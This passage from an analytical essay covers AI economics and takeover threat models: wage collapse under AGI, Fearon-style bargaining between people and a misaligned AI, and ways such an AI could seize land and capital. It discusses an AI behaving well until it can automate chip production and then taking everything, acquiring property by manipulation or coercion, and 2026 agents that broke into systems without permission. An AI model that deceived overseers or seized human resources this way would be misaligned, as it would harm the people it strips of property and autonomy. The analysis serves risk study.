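In the first row, a thousand times as many workers share the same factories. In the second, they also have a thousand times as many factories, but no more land, and the wage still halves. Technology has to become twice as good to restore the wage.

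The first row shows Barnett's worry about the years just after AGI arrives. Doubling the American railway network would take a lot of planning and many slow permits, while the world's computing power doubles every few years. If AI workers multiplied that much faster than the things they work with, such as railways, wages could crash. But AI workers could also build railways and do research, and Barnett thinks new technology may well keep wages up for many years, or even raise them.

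Barnett is gloomier about the long run, because technology can't improve for ever. Growth of 1 per cent a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress slows, adding more AIs to the same land lowers wages. That seems right, but it gives little indication of when wages would fall. Even at 30 per cent a year, technology would take about 1,100 years to improve by that much. The real limit could be much nearer, but he doesn't estimate it.

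In January 2025 he guessed that there was about a one in three chance that wages would fall below subsistence by 2045, and about a two in three chance by 2125. He allowed for laws that protect human jobs, customers who prefer to hire people, and a period when nobody trusts AI to manage things. He didn't calculate these figures from the model.

### The floor under wages

Barnett's historical evidence comes from the time before the Industrial Revolution, when the economy worked much as Thomas Malthus described. For thousands of years farmland was scarce and technology improved slowly. As the population grew, each extra farmhand added less to the harvest, and wages fell until they barely kept a worker alive. When wages fell below that level, people starved, labour became scarcer and wages recovered. After the Industrial Revolution, invention outpaced population growth and wages rose well above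 what a worker needed to survive.

JVI's *Labor Market Challenges in the Age of AI* (2024), a set of slides from a training institute in Vienna, describes the same history in terms of the scarce input, which was land in Malthus's time and labour in the industrial age. AI would let an economy reproduce labour, as it could in Malthus's time, but with technology speeding up instead of standing still.

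History therefore supports Barnett's claim that scarce land can hold wages down, and his critics' claim that invention can raise them. It offers no good parallel for wages that stay below subsistence, because hunger used to reduce the number of workers, and wages then recovered. With AGI, machines would replace the people who starved, and wages would not recover. Firms would keep adding machines as long as each one earned more than it cost to run. Wages could then fall as low as the cost of running a machine, which may be less than a person needs to live, just as a horse's work stopped paying for its feed.

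Barnett expects this cost to be low. People get tired, lose concentration and forget things, so an AI without these weaknesses would get more done per unit of energy even if its hardware were no more efficient than a brain.

A person needs about 2.4 kilowatt-hours of food energy a day. Suppose, for illustration, that growing and delivering the food takes twenty times as much, or 48 kilowatt-hours, while a machine does the person's daily work on 10. If energy were the only cost, competition from machines would push the daily wage down to the price of 10 kilowatt-hours, about a fifth of the price of the food. Cheaper energy wouldn't help, because it would lower the wage and the price of food by the same proportion. The person could live on the wage only if the machine used at least 48 kilowatt-hours, or if its hardware cost enough to make up the difference. The comparison has to use a machine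 that does the job at which the person is hardest to replace, because that job sets Restrepo's ceiling on pay.

### What the wage would buy

Restrepo's proof that total wages never fall below their starting level seems to contradict Barnett because the proof leaves out land. If land's exponent in Barnett's model is zero, wages also hold steady when labour and capital grow together. Barnett and Restrepo disagree about how scarce land and energy will be and how far technology can make up for that scarcity.

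Even a wage that buys as much average output as before might not buy enough food. In the last row of the table, the wage is back where it started, but land costs a thousand times as much. Anything that takes a lot of land to produce, such as food, therefore becomes more expensive for a worker whose pay hasn't changed. Better technology can't make land more affordable for workers in this model, because it raises wages and rents by the same proportion.

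How much the price of food rises depends on how much of its cost is land, which here includes energy that machines could use instead. The next table shows the case where the wage stays steady, as in that last row, and farming technology has doubled along with everything else.

| Land and energy as a share of the cost of food | Food the wage buys, compared with before | Total improvement in farming needed to keep it level |
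|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 2 times |
| 20% | 50% | 4 times |
| 50% | 6% | 32 times |

In the bottom row, anyone who used to spend more than 6 per cent of their wage on essential food would go hungry, even though their wage had not fallen.

Wages could also become too low to buy enough food long before the economy had grown a thousandfold. Suppose a worker's wage buys five times the food they need, technology doesn't change, and labour and capital grow at the same rate. If land and energy make up half the cost of food, the wage would buy only just enough food once labour and capital had grown 25-fold. The wage's value in average goods wouldn't fall to a fifth of its starting level until they had grown nearly ten millionfold. Forecasting wages without considering the price of food could therefore mean missing most of the danger.

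If land became expensive, farmers could use less of it, for instance by growing crops indoors under lamps, but the lamps would use electricity, which the machines also need. The optimistic result is most likely to hold if the supply of energy and usable land grows about as fast as the machine economy, or if growing food comes to require very little of either. Smith proposes that governments reserve land and energy for people, but they could not do so after a takeover, when people could hope for these market wages at best.

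### Wages that rise before they fall

Rising wages in the early years of advanced AI would not show that Barnett was wrong. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) model an economy in which all work consists of many small tasks, each of which takes a machine a certain amount of computing. Adding up a spreadsheet takes very little, while walking over rough ground takes a lot, although people do it without thinking. As technology improves, machines can do more of these tasks.

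Automation helps workers at first because production still requires the tasks that machines can't do. Workers concentrate on those tasks, and their work becomes more valuable as machines do more of everything else. Eventually too few of these tasks remain to occupy everyone. Some people then have to do work that machines can also do, and every worker's wage falls to what it costs to use a machine for that work.

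Wages can fall sharply while some tasks still need a person. In one of Korinek and Suh's examples, the economy has ten units of capital for each worker. Wages rise until machines can do roughly 80 per cent of the tasks, but fall by about 85 per cent by the time machines can do 91 per cent.

Korinek and Suh also simulate four possible futures.

| Scenario | How automation proceeds | What happens to wages |
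|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year | They keep rising, by about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | Machines can do everything within 20 years | They rise slightly, then collapse before full automation |
| Aggressive AGI | Machines can do everything within 5 years | They collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Machines quickly take over many tasks, but some always remain | They collapse, then recover from about year 9 |

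The 5 and 20 years are assumptions taken from a 2023 estimate by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton. The results depend on how fast automation proceeds relative to investment. If some tasks always remain for people, faster automation raises wage growth up to a point, because investment keeps pace and each worker has more capital to work with. With Korinek and Suh's figures, wages grow fastest when machines take over 9 per cent of the remaining tasks each year. Above 18 per cent, investment can't keep up and wages collapse.

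The starting figures imply a wage of about 1.4 units of output, which drops to 0.5 in the collapse, a little over a third of its starting level. If food prices stayed the same, many workers in rich countries could still feed themselves on a third of their present wage, but many in poor countries could not. The model has no separate price for food, so it can't show how many people would fall below subsistence.

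The outlook gets worse when Korinek and Suh add a resource that nobody can produce, such as minerals, and give it a tenth of all income. Wages then peak after about ten years even in the business-as-usual scenario, and after 25 years workers earn no more than machines. People in the model stop adding machines once a machine earns only 14 per cent of its cost each year, 10 per cent to cover wear and 4 per cent to reward savers for waiting. A worker who is interchangeable with a unit of machinery ends up earning the same 0.14, compared with 0.5 when every input can grow. Barnett derives much the same floor in a different way.

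Korinek and Suh also describe ways to avoid the collapse. If AI speeds up research, it could raise wages along with every other kind of income. Society could also keep human labour scarce by reserving enough jobs for people, such as those of priests and judges, though after a takeover the AI would decide whether to do that.

### How fast machine work is getting cheaper

If the cost of machines ends up as the floor under wages, how quickly wages could fall depends on how fast that cost is falling. For work done on a computer, estimates of that rate depend on what one measures.

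Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, calculated the cost of running AI models on science, mathematics and programming tests by multiplying the number of tokens (small pieces of text) each model used by the price per token. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the cost of reaching a given score fell five- to tenfold a year. They attribute about a threefold annual fall to better algorithms, and the rest to cheaper hardware and stronger competition.

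Over the same period, the cost of running the best models rose by between 3 and 18 times a year, because they were bigger and generated longer reasoning. So the high cost of running AI may protect a worker whose job it can only just do, but probably not for long.

Epoch AI estimates an even faster fall, of thirteenfold a year. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu 2026), an index of list prices across the market, shows a much slower one. Allowing for improvements in quality, Zhu estimates that the price per token fell by about 40 per cent a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with a margin of error from 10 to 59 per cent. Half of the fall happened in two months, and prices did not fall at all from January to July 2026. Zhu has withdrawn an earlier version's result for the price of a completed task, because the data can't show whether that price rose or fell.

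These estimates conflict less than they seem to, because Zhu tracks posted prices across the whole range of models, while Epoch AI looks for the lowest price of reaching a given level of performance. Zhu's task prices cover only 14 of the 87 models behind Epoch AI's figure, so they can't test that figure. An employer deciding whether to replace someone would look for the cheapest model that could do the job, so the estimates of a faster fall in prices are more relevant here, although test scores are a poor guide to whether a model could do a job.

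According to Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, the best current models cost roughly 3 per cent as much as a person on tasks long enough that the models succeed only half the time. But a firm would also have to pay someone to find the failures, which could cost more than the attempts. In a November 2026 test listed in Epoch AI's *Publications*, six leading models tried real work from Epoch AI's staff, and none met its standard for an employee. Since AI is already cheap, its inability to do whole jobs reliably seems to be the main thing protecting workers at present.

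If that protection failed, the number of AI workers could grow quickly. Epoch AI found that the capacity to run AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves, had grown 4.6-fold in a year, a rate that would increase it a thousandfold in about four and a half years. In October 2026, Epoch AI also reported that the data centres and chips on the way could support more agents than the United States has workers. If agents doubled the country's effective workforce while capital and technology stayed the same, wages in the example from Barnett's model would fall by about 24 per cent.

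These prices don't cover manual work, for which an AI needs a body. Suppose a robot costs $60,000 and works at half a person's speed. If it lasts five years and runs for 6,000 hours a year, it costs $4 for each hour of human work it replaces, before electricity and repairs. If it lasts only one year and runs for 2,000 hours, that cost rises to $60. The first robot would undercut most manual workers in rich countries, but the second hardly any. Cheaper computing would help a robot decide what to do but wouldn't make its joints last longer.

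### What would settle it

The most direct evidence would be how much food, energy and housing low-paid workers can buy with an hour's work as AI spreads. Wages alone could be misleading, because they might rise while rents and electricity bills rose faster, or fall while cheap automated farming made food easier to afford.

Better cost figures would also help. For office work, they would need to cover whole jobs, including failed attempts and the time people spend checking the results. Zhu recommends measuring each month how many tokens models use to complete a task. Without that measurement, nobody can tell whether finished work is getting cheaper. For manual work, the figures would need to give a robot's cost per hour of human work it replaces, measured after the robot has run long enough to show how often it breaks.

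For wages to keep up with food prices, farming would have to improve fast enough to make up for scarce land and energy. In Korinek and Suh's baseline AGI scenario, the economy eventually grows by 18 per cent a year. If labour and capital grew that fast in the example of Barnett's model, technology would have to improve by only 1.7 per cent a year for a wage to keep buying the same amount of average goods. But if land and energy made up half the cost of food, farming would have to improve by nearly 9 per cent a year. If it improved by 2 per cent a year, the amount of food a wage could buy would halve every eleven years.

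## Whether land and capital would be easy to take

People whose wages no longer bought enough food would have to live on what they owned, so their survival could depend on how hard their property was to seize. Under the rule that a powerful agent would take someone's property when V − C > H, pessimists tend to treat C, the cost of taking it, as close to zero. Barnett argues for compromise partly from research on the causes of war, which suggests that even a small C gives both sides a reason not to fight.

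### Why both sides lose by fighting

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist Fearon (1995) asks why wars happen when they destroy lives and property, and both sides would do better to agree in advance on the result a war would bring. He imagines two players who can either split $100 or fight over it. Fighting costs each player $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the full $100, so a fight is worth $30 to each on average. Neither should accept less than $30, but any split that gives each player between $31 and $69 is better for both than fighting.

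The same reasoning works when the sides are unequal. Let p be an AI's chance of beating people in a war, a what the war would cost the AI, and b what it would cost people, with both costs measured as shares of everything in dispute. If neither side likes gambling for its own sake, both prefer peace as long as the AI's share x satisfies

p − a < x < p + b.

If an AI would win 95 per cent of the prize on average by fighting, but use up resources worth 3 per cent of it, the AI would accept no less than 92 per cent. People could then keep at most 8 per cent, with five of those points coming from their chance of winning and three from the resources the AI would save by not fighting. If the AI were certain to win, only the three points would remain, so people facing an overwhelmingly strong AI could keep at most the value of the resources it would use to defeat them.

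People might well get less. If they would lose 4 per cent by going to war, fighting is worth only 1 per cent to them, and an AI that could make a single final offer would offer barely more than that. If they expected defeat to mean death, they would probably accept almost anything.

Fearon measures the losses from war relative to what a side hopes to win. An AI that planned to settle other star systems might see a war that wrecked half the world's factories as a minor loss. The same war would seem a major loss to an AI that already had most of what it wanted and little to gain from Earth.

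War is still possible in this model if the two sides disagree about who would win and can't settle the question by talking. They may also find a good bargain but have no way to make each other keep it, or they may want something that can't be divided, such as a throne. Fearon doubts that indivisible goods matter much, because countries can usually offer money or concessions on something else, as when the United States bought Louisiana and Alaska. Powell (2006) argues that a peaceful bargain exists even when the prize can't be divided. Land, electricity and compute are easy to divide anyway, so the danger with AI would come from disagreement about strength or from broken promises.

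### Barnett's use of the model

Barnett made this argument in April 2024, in an online discussion of the philosopher Leonard Dung's paper *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*. Dung argues that by 2100 people will be able to build AI capable of disempowering humanity, that somebody will build it, and that some of it will be misaligned. He concludes that such an AI would try to disempower people, because doing so would help it achieve a wide range of goals.

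Barnett rejects the last step, arguing that whether two parties go to war has little to do with whether they share values. Economists often model strangers, companies and countries as caring nothing for each other, and those models seldom predict war as the normal outcome. He also argues that the models' assumptions hold even when one side is much more powerful.

Barnett is right that a peaceful bargain can exist however unequal the two sides are, but the more unequal they are, the less people would get from it. An AI with a 99.9 per cent chance of winning a war that would cost it 0.1 per cent of what is at stake would leave people at most 0.2 per cent. People could therefore lose almost all their property without a war. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein limits his use of the model to AIs roughly as powerful as people, because the stronger side's costs shrink as the gap widens.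 He compares the extreme case to people stepping on anthills.

In his reply to Barnett, Dung argued that a single, sufficiently powerful agent that cared nothing for people would plausibly take control of them. If the AIs were divided or cared about people a little, he thought the outcome was hard to predict.

### Disagreeing about who would win

A critic in the same discussion suggested that an AI might put its chance of winning at 99 per cent while people put theirs at 50 per cent. Together, the two sides would then expect to win 149 per cent of the prize. They could agree only if their combined losses from a war would equal at least 49 per cent of the prize.

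Goldstein gives several reasons to expect such disagreements. Test scores don't translate into odds of victory, and people and AIs have never fought a war that we could learn from. Some weapons that kill people have no effect on computers. He also expects many people to be overconfident, because they will assume that AIs could never be more than obedient tools.

An AI could try to prove its strength, but it might lose its advantage by doing so. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, Japan's forces were better than most Russians believed. Fearon explains that the Russians had no reason to believe Japan if it simply told them this, and that revealing how it planned to win might have ruined the plan. An AI that had found a hidden way into a country's power grid would have a similar problem, because people would block it once the AI showed it to them.

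Barnett answered that people are already irrational, yet most countries are at peace most of the time. He didn't see why replacing one irrational side with a more rational one should make war more likely. The critic replied that people have long experience of fighting each other, so they can judge their chances better than they could against an AI. Barnett accepted that a war was plausible but not that it was the default outcome, and he doubted that all the people would be on one side and all the AIs on the other.

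This disagreement matters most while the two sides are fairly evenly matched. A superintelligence could probably show enough of its power to leave little doubt. That would make war less likely, but people would also see how little they could demand.

### A promise that a growing AI can't make binding

Even if both sides knew the odds of winning a war, they would change as AI improved. Suppose the world's output is 1 unit a year, and people value each year's income at 95 per cent of the previous year's, so 1 unit a year forever is worth 20 units to them today. The AI has a 30 per cent chance of winning a war now and a 95 per cent chance from next year. Each side would lose one year's output in a war, and the winner would keep everything from then on.

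Fighting now is worth 13 to people (70 per cent of 20, minus 1 for the cost of the war) and 5 to the AI. A permanent agreement that gave people 70 per cent of output would be worth 14 to them and 6 to the AI, so both should prefer it. But next year a war would be worth nothing to people, so the AI could then demand everything. The most it can reliably give them is therefore this year's whole output, which is worth 1. If people foresee this, they attack now, because fighting is worth more to them than that offer.

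Fearon stresses that the declining side fights because it fears the peace it would have to accept once its rival had grown stronger, even if it doesn't expect a later attack. German leaders in 1914 worried about Russia's growing army for this reason. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans, but nobody would have trusted it to keep that promise once it was stronger.

Barnett sees no good reason to expect a commitment problem between people and AIs, but Goldstein thinks one is especially likely, because more computing power makes AI more capable, new abilities can appear suddenly, and AI may help to improve AI. He notes that sudden jumps in power are probably more dangerous than steady growth, because two sides can adjust a bargain as the balance of power gradually changes. Under steady growth, peace could last while people's share shrank with each new bargain.

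A powerful AI might try to reassure people by giving up some of its strength. In the model, a rising power can gain by doing this if that prevents an attack. The AI might leave people in charge of its electricity supply, or agree to a device that would destroy its chips if it broke its word. But Goldstein points out that accepting an off-switch makes the AI weaker, so an agreement about one is also an agreement about power. People would also need to be sure the AI couldn't disable the switch later. The critic in the 2024 discussion asked how they could know such a mechanism wasn't a trick.

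Land and capital create a similar difficulty because they can help their holder take more. In 1939 the Soviet Union wanted some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, which Stalin seems to have thought necessary to defend Leningrad. The Finns refused, in large part because they expected him to use the islands to press for more, and the Winter War followed. An AI that received power stations and chip factories in a settlement would likewise be stronger in the next negotiation.

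A large advantage from striking first could rule out any stable peace. Suppose an AI would win 70 per cent of the time if it attacked first but only 40 per cent if people did, and each side would lose the equivalent of 10 per cent of the prize by fighting. To prefer peace to a surprise attack, the AI would need at least 60 per cent of the prize and people at least 50, so no division could satisfy both. Repeated dealings don't solve this, because the loser may not survive to take part in them. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages have caused many wars by themselves, since European countries had been at peace with the same weapons before July 1914. He thinks these advantages mostly leave less room for a bargain when something else has already gone wrong.

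Goldstein adds that a limited war over property could easily become a total one. Human armies often stop at a border or a river, or spare cities because they want their own cities spared. AIs might have no cities or civilians, and their data centres might be inside human cities. He suggests giving AIs a territory of their own, such as Antarctica, so that a dispute would have an obvious place to stop. That could help keep the peace between roughly equal sides, but a border wouldn't restrain an AI that could cross it at no risk.

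### What a conqueror gets

Powerful countries today mostly trade with weak ones instead of seizing them, and the economist Garett Jones has cited this as evidence against AI doom. *AGI and War* argues that this restraint depends on people being the most valuable part of an economy, so that an invader who kills them destroys most of the value it could seize.

AGI could change this. Suppose a country earns 100 today, 60 from human work and 40 from land and capital. An invader who drove everyone out would get at most 40, and probably much less until they found people to run the factories. Now suppose AI raises the country's income to 1,000, of which human work accounts for 10. An AI that drove everyone out would lose only 1 per cent of the income.

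Alliances, nuclear weapons and resistance to foreign rule also discourage conquest today, so a fall in the value of human work wouldn't necessarily bring conquest back. But it would remove one reason conquest is a bad investment, and the others might not deter an AI strong enough to ignore armies.

Oil is a rough example of wealth that needs few workers. When Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, the wealth it seized lay mostly underground and didn't depend on the Kuwaitis' goodwill. Iraq lost it only because a much stronger coalition intervened. A losing side can still do great damage, as Iraq's retreating troops did when they set fire to more than 600 oil wells. But crews put out the last of the fires before the end of 1991, and nearly all the oil was still in the ground.

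People might threaten to destroy their power stations and factories. This could deter an AI that needed those facilities soon, but people might not carry out the threat, because they would lose their own electricity too. They could do much less to make land, sunlight or minerals unusable. An AI that expected to use the planet for millions of years might still gain more by taking it than by leaving people alone, even if that led to a large nuclear war.

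### Georgia and the Cherokees

The Cherokees' dispossession shows how quickly owners can lose land when a stronger neighbour wants it and has no use for them. In the 1820s the Cherokees farmed land in Georgia and nearby states, and treaties with the United States recognised it as theirs. They traded with settlers, adopted a written constitution in 1827 and started a newspaper the following year. None of this reduced the demand for their land, which grew when gold was discovered there.

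Georgia declared that its own laws applied on Cherokee land and gave much of the land to white settlers by lottery. In 1832 the Supreme Court ruled in *Worcester v. Georgia* that the state's laws had no force there, but nobody made Georgia obey. Three years later a small group of Cherokees, without their government's authority, signed a treaty that gave up the nation's eastern lands for $5 million. The Senate approved the treaty by 31 votes to 15, just enough for the required two-thirds majority. In 1838 soldiers rounded up most of the Cherokees who remained. About 16,000 people had to move west, and by a common estimate some 4,000 of them died.

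The United States made its first treaty with the Cherokees in 1785, when it was weak and in debt and a treaty cost less than a war. By 1830 it was much stronger, with nearly 13 million people, and the treaty had become an obstacle to taking Cherokee land.

This is one case that ended badly, and many small countries today keep their land beside neighbours that could overrun them. The settlers also wanted farmland, whereas an AI might care more about sunny deserts or outer space. But the Cherokees had some protection that people might lack under a misaligned AI. Many Americans opposed the removal on moral grounds, which helps explain the close vote, and the government wanted the Cherokees out of the way rather than dead.

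The Cherokees survived as a nation partly because the government still had land further west that few settlers wanted. An AI using most of the Earth's surface might have nowhere to send people, so losing their property could be much more likely to kill them.

### What would make seizure expensive

An AI that took over soon would still need people to keep its hardware running. Making chips requires mines, chemical plants, electricity and factories full of specialised machines. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the finest circuits, and it depends on thousands of suppliers. An AI that killed or scattered the people who do this work might win the war but be unable to replace its computers as they wore out. If chip production stopped and a fifth of the remaining chips failed each year, the AI would have about a tenth of its original chips left after ten years.

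In the bargaining formula, this dependence raises a, the AI's cost of war. If a victorious AI lost the equivalent of 50 per cent of the prize instead of 3 per cent, people could hold out for more than half of the prize, even with almost no chance of winning a war. This dependence is probably the best reason to think property would be safe from the first AIs capable of beating an army.

If an AI still needed human workers, that need would protect some people much more than others. The AI would need engineers, miners and electricians, but not a factory's shareholders or landlord. It could take the factory and go on paying the staff, as governments have often done when they nationalised an industry. Workers could refuse to work unless the AI respected everyone's property, but they would have to stick together, and the AI could offer some of them a better deal.

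The protection would also last only until robots could do the work. An AI that understood its position could wait, keep its promises and spend its income on automating the supply of chips. Its good behaviour in those years would be weak evidence of what it would do afterwards, because it would have the same reason to behave well whether or not it meant to seize everything later.

Rival AIs could keep attacks on people risky for longer. An AI that used its strength to fight people might leave itself open to attack by the others, and some of them might defend human owners to keep a competitor from growing. Smaller countries have often survived between larger ones for similar reasons.

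But rivals can also agree to divide what a weaker party owns. Russia and Prussia took parts of Poland in 1772, 1793 and 1795. Austria joined them in 1772 and 1795, and the last partition left no Polish state. Fearon describes a wider practice called compensation, in which a power that gained territory was expected to let its rivals gain some too, so that they had less reason to attack it. AIs that wanted to avoid fighting each other might divide human property in the same way. The bargaining model would then explain why the AIs stayed at peace with each other, but they would do so by taking people's property.

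Having many AIs helps most if at least one strong AI gains more from protecting people than from joining the others. It might do so if it had human customers or cared somewhat about people.

### Taking without force

An AI might not need to fight for property. The critic of Barnett's argument thought people who accepted peace without firm guarantees would probably lose what they had fairly soon, perhaps gradually through scams, persuasion, blackmail and theft. By then people would consume far more than they produced, so society would have little incentive to protect them. The critic compared people in this position to landlords after communist takeovers.

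Theft by computer is the easiest kind to picture. In 2026 AI developers disclosed several cases in which their agents had got into other organisations' computer systems without permission, often during security tests. These cases show that a capable agent may ignore someone else's ownership when it gets in the way of a task, and that the safeguards of the time didn't reliably stop it. They don't show that AIs want property of their own, or that they would seize land and factories if they could. People had set the agents' tasks, some of which involved breaking into computers, and the developers could still shut the agents down.

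Persuasion would be harder to stop, because a sale to a manipulative buyer looks like any other sale. If an AI could reliably talk owners into bad bargains, it could acquire a lot of land and capital without breaking any contract. Courts can cancel a sale that depended on fraud or undue pressure, but someone has to notice the manipulation first, and the victim might be the least likely to notice it.

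Whoever controls the law can also take property openly. If a piece of land brings in rent of 5 a year, a new tax of 5 a year would leave the owner with the title but no income. A government could get much the same result by banning the land's most profitable use or by letting inflation destroy the value of savings and bonds.

Native Americans lost far more land in this way after the main wars against them ended. In 1887 Congress passed a law that divided many reservations into family plots and opened much of the remainder to settlers. Many families later sold their plots under pressure or lost them because they couldn't pay taxes. Native American landholdings fell from about 138 million acres in 1887 to 48 million in 1934. Supporters of the law said, some of them apparently sincerely, that private ownership would help Native Americans.

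Governments might become more willing to do such things even if no AI told them to. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), compare AGI to oil. A government funded by taxes on workers has a reason to educate them, keep them healthy and respect their property. A government funded by oil can neglect them, and Drago and Laine expect one funded by the output of AI to be tempted to do the same.

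Oil states have a mixed record. Norway was a strong democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Several Gulf monarchies tax their citizens very little and still give them generous benefits. This may be partly because rulers fear revolt and need soldiers and police who will obey them. If machines did that work too, rulers would have less reason to keep citizens content. Institutions built beforehand might still protect people, as they have in Norway, but only if those who ran the machines kept obeying the law.

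*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) extends this argument beyond governments. It argues that economies, states and cultures have served human interests partly because they needed people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. As AI replaced people in these roles, people would lose influence over all three, and a loss in one could speed up losses in the others. For instance, companies that had grown rich from AI could lobby for laws that favoured automation, which would make them richer. People could end up unable to enforce their claims even if no AI planned a takeover.

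The bargaining model helps explain why people might not resist. Suppose they lose 2 per cent of their remaining property each year, and resisting would cost them 5 per cent of it. People who looked only one year ahead would never resist, and after 35 years they would have lost half of what they owned. Anyone who foresaw these losses would have a reason to resist at the start, when people were still strong enough to succeed. But people would have lost very little by then, and many would doubt that the losses would continue.

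## Whether gains from trade would be a reason to spare people

An AI that no longer feared resistance could ignore the people on a piece of useful land, trade with them, take the land and get rid of them, or take the land and force them to work. The theorem of comparative advantage compares only the first two options, so it can't show which of the four is best for the AI.

### Four choices and a rule

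Suppose some land would be worth 100 a year to an AI that used it itself. The people living there sell the AI goods worth 10 a year to it, and it pays them 4.

| The AI's choice | What it gains each year |
|---|---|
| Ignore the people | 0 |
| Trade with them | 10 − 4 = 6 |
| Take the land and remove them | 100, minus the cost of taking it |
| Take the land and make them work | 100 + 10, minus the cost of taking the land and of keeping and guarding the workers |

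For the AI, trading with people is better than getting nothing from them, but removing them is better still unless it costs more than 94 a year. Lower prices would hardly protect people, because even if they gave their goods away, the AI would gain only 10 by leaving them there. It would still take the land if that cost less than 90.

Most of the cost of a conquest comes all at once. An AI that could earn 10 per cent a year on other investments would treat a one-off cost of 940 as equivalent to 94 a year. If it could earn only 1 per cent, the conquest would have to cost 9,400 to deter the AI.

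In general, the AI leaves people where they are if

G + W ≥ V − C,

where G is what it gains by trading with them, W is what it would give up for their welfare, V is the value of their resources to it, and C is the cost of taking them, all per year. The simpler rule V − C > H counts everything a person produces as a reason to leave them alone. G counts only what the AI has left after paying for it.

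Some animals do well under this rule. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* gives the example of bees. People could probably wipe bees out, but they protect them because bees pollinate crops. A hive takes up almost nothing that people want, so V is tiny, and pollinating crops by other means would be expensive, so G is large. People are in a worse position than bees because they occupy a lot of land and an AI might not need anything they do.

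The gains from trade also last only as long as the stronger side has no substitute for what the weaker side provides. In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, observes that people keep cows partly because nobody can yet turn a cow's matter into something more useful than a cow. He thinks the number of cows might collapse if laboratories learned to grow meat cheaply.

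### Losing land without dying

The AI could also take people's land and move them to land worth only 3 a year to it, where they would go on making the same goods for the same price. It would still gain 6 a year from trade and give up only 3 for the land, so it would be 3 a year better off than if it had killed them, as long as moving them costs no more than killing them.

Trade might therefore save people's lives even if it is far too small to protect their property. People have to be worth more to the AI than the land under their homes to keep those homes, but they only have to be worth more than the least valuable land they can live on to stay alive. If they produced nothing there, the AI would spare them only if it cared about them enough to give up 3 a year.

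The cheapest land might become more valuable, though. Deserts are poor for farming but good for solar panels, so an AI that kept building might soon want the land it had sent people to. If the value of that land rose from 3 to 30, the 6 from trade would no longer cover it. People would also have to be able to live there on what they grew and the 4 they earned.

### Who gets the gains

Suppose people give up 2 units of value to make goods worth 10 to an AI, leaving a gain of 8 to divide. An AI with no competitors could offer slightly more than 2, since people would do worse by refusing. If a second AI would pay up to 9 for the same goods, the first would have to pay about 9 to get them.

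A single buyer that controlled everything else could push the price even lower by making refusal more painful, for example by charging rent for people's fields or cutting off their water until they agreed to its terms. People could refuse together, but the AI would lose only the 6 a year it had been gaining from the trade.

Competition between AI buyers would raise people's income but reduce what the AIs gain from the trade. At a price of 9, the buyer gains only 1 a year. It would then have little reason to protect its suppliers from a third AI that wanted their land, since saving them would be worth at most that much to it. A higher price would therefore help people buy food but give the AI less reason to keep them alive, even when both sides gain from trade.

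### A model in which people gain nothing

*Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* describes an economy in which people would get nothing from much stronger AIs, even if the AIs used no force. Each agent, human or AI, spends a fixed share of its money on its own products and the rest on other agents' products. The total amount of money never changes, and each agent wants the greatest benefit per period in the long run.

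In this economy, a better product isn't always worth buying, because money you spend on someone else's products may be slow to come back to you. Suppose you get 10 units of benefit from each dollar you spend on your own products and 18 from each dollar you spend on a partner's, and the partner spends everything on yours. If you buy only from yourself, you end up with all the money and get 10 units for every dollar in the economy. If you buy only from your partner, you each hold half the money, so you get 18 units on half the dollars, which averages 9 for every dollar in the economy. In any equilibrium with only two agents, neither buys from the other unless doing so would at least double the benefit each gets from a dollar.

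The result is harsher with two strong agents and two weak ones. The strong agents never buy from the weak ones, because they get more for a dollar by spending it on their own products. A weak agent that buys from a strong one never gets the money back, so if it keeps buying, it eventually runs out. In equilibrium, therefore, the two groups don't trade.

This depends heavily on how the model treats prices. The benefit from a dollar's worth of human work is fixed, so people can't attract customers by charging less. The model also doesn't distinguish between kinds of product, so people can't be relatively better at one than at another. Comparative advantage relies on both possibilities. The strong agents also need to be only slightly better than the weak ones. By the same reasoning, a rich country would never trade with a slightly poorer one, but countries do this all the time. Cai and colleagues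 say they plan to add different kinds of product in later work.

In the model, if an AI wanted nothing that people sold, people could not earn the money to buy its products. They could still make things for each other, as they did before, because nobody in the model needs land or can take it. So the model covers the first of the AI's four choices, ignoring people, which is a fairly mild outcome as long as they keep their land.

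### Making people work

An employer that can use force has less need to compete for workers. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2011), in *The Economics of Labor Coercion*, model an employer that can spend money on what they call "guns". In the lecture slides *Labor Coercion* (2017), Acemoglu writes the value of turning down the job as

ū − g,

where ū is what the worker could get elsewhere and g is the amount of force. If a worker could get 5 elsewhere, the employer has to offer a job worth at least 5 to her. Force that lowers the value of refusing by 4 allows the employer to offer a job worth only 1. The worker may accept without the employer ever having to carry out the threat.

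Acemoglu and Wolitzky find that force makes people work harder, and that employers gain more from force when they want harder work. Greater demand for labour therefore leads to more coercion. Workers with better alternatives work less hard and suffer less coercion. Coercion always lowers the combined welfare of employers and workers.

These results are worrying for the period when an AI would still need people. If it had too few robots, it would want a lot of human work, and people who had lost their land would have poor alternatives. Both would make force more attractive. So an AI that kept people alive because their work was useful could also enslave them for that reason. Some people would be harder to force than others, since Acemoglu and Wolitzky find that coercion works better in industries where workers don't have to invest in skills for a particular employer. An AI might find it easier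 to force someone to dig ore than to make an engineer learn its chip designs.

Replacing human labour with machines could make coercion either more or less likely. A shortage of workers encourages coercion by raising the price of what they produce, but discourages it by giving them better alternatives. Historians have used both effects to explain how serfdom changed when labour became scarce in Europe. Plentiful machine labour would reverse both effects. There would be less to gain from forcing people to work, but they would have fewer alternatives and so be easier to coerce.

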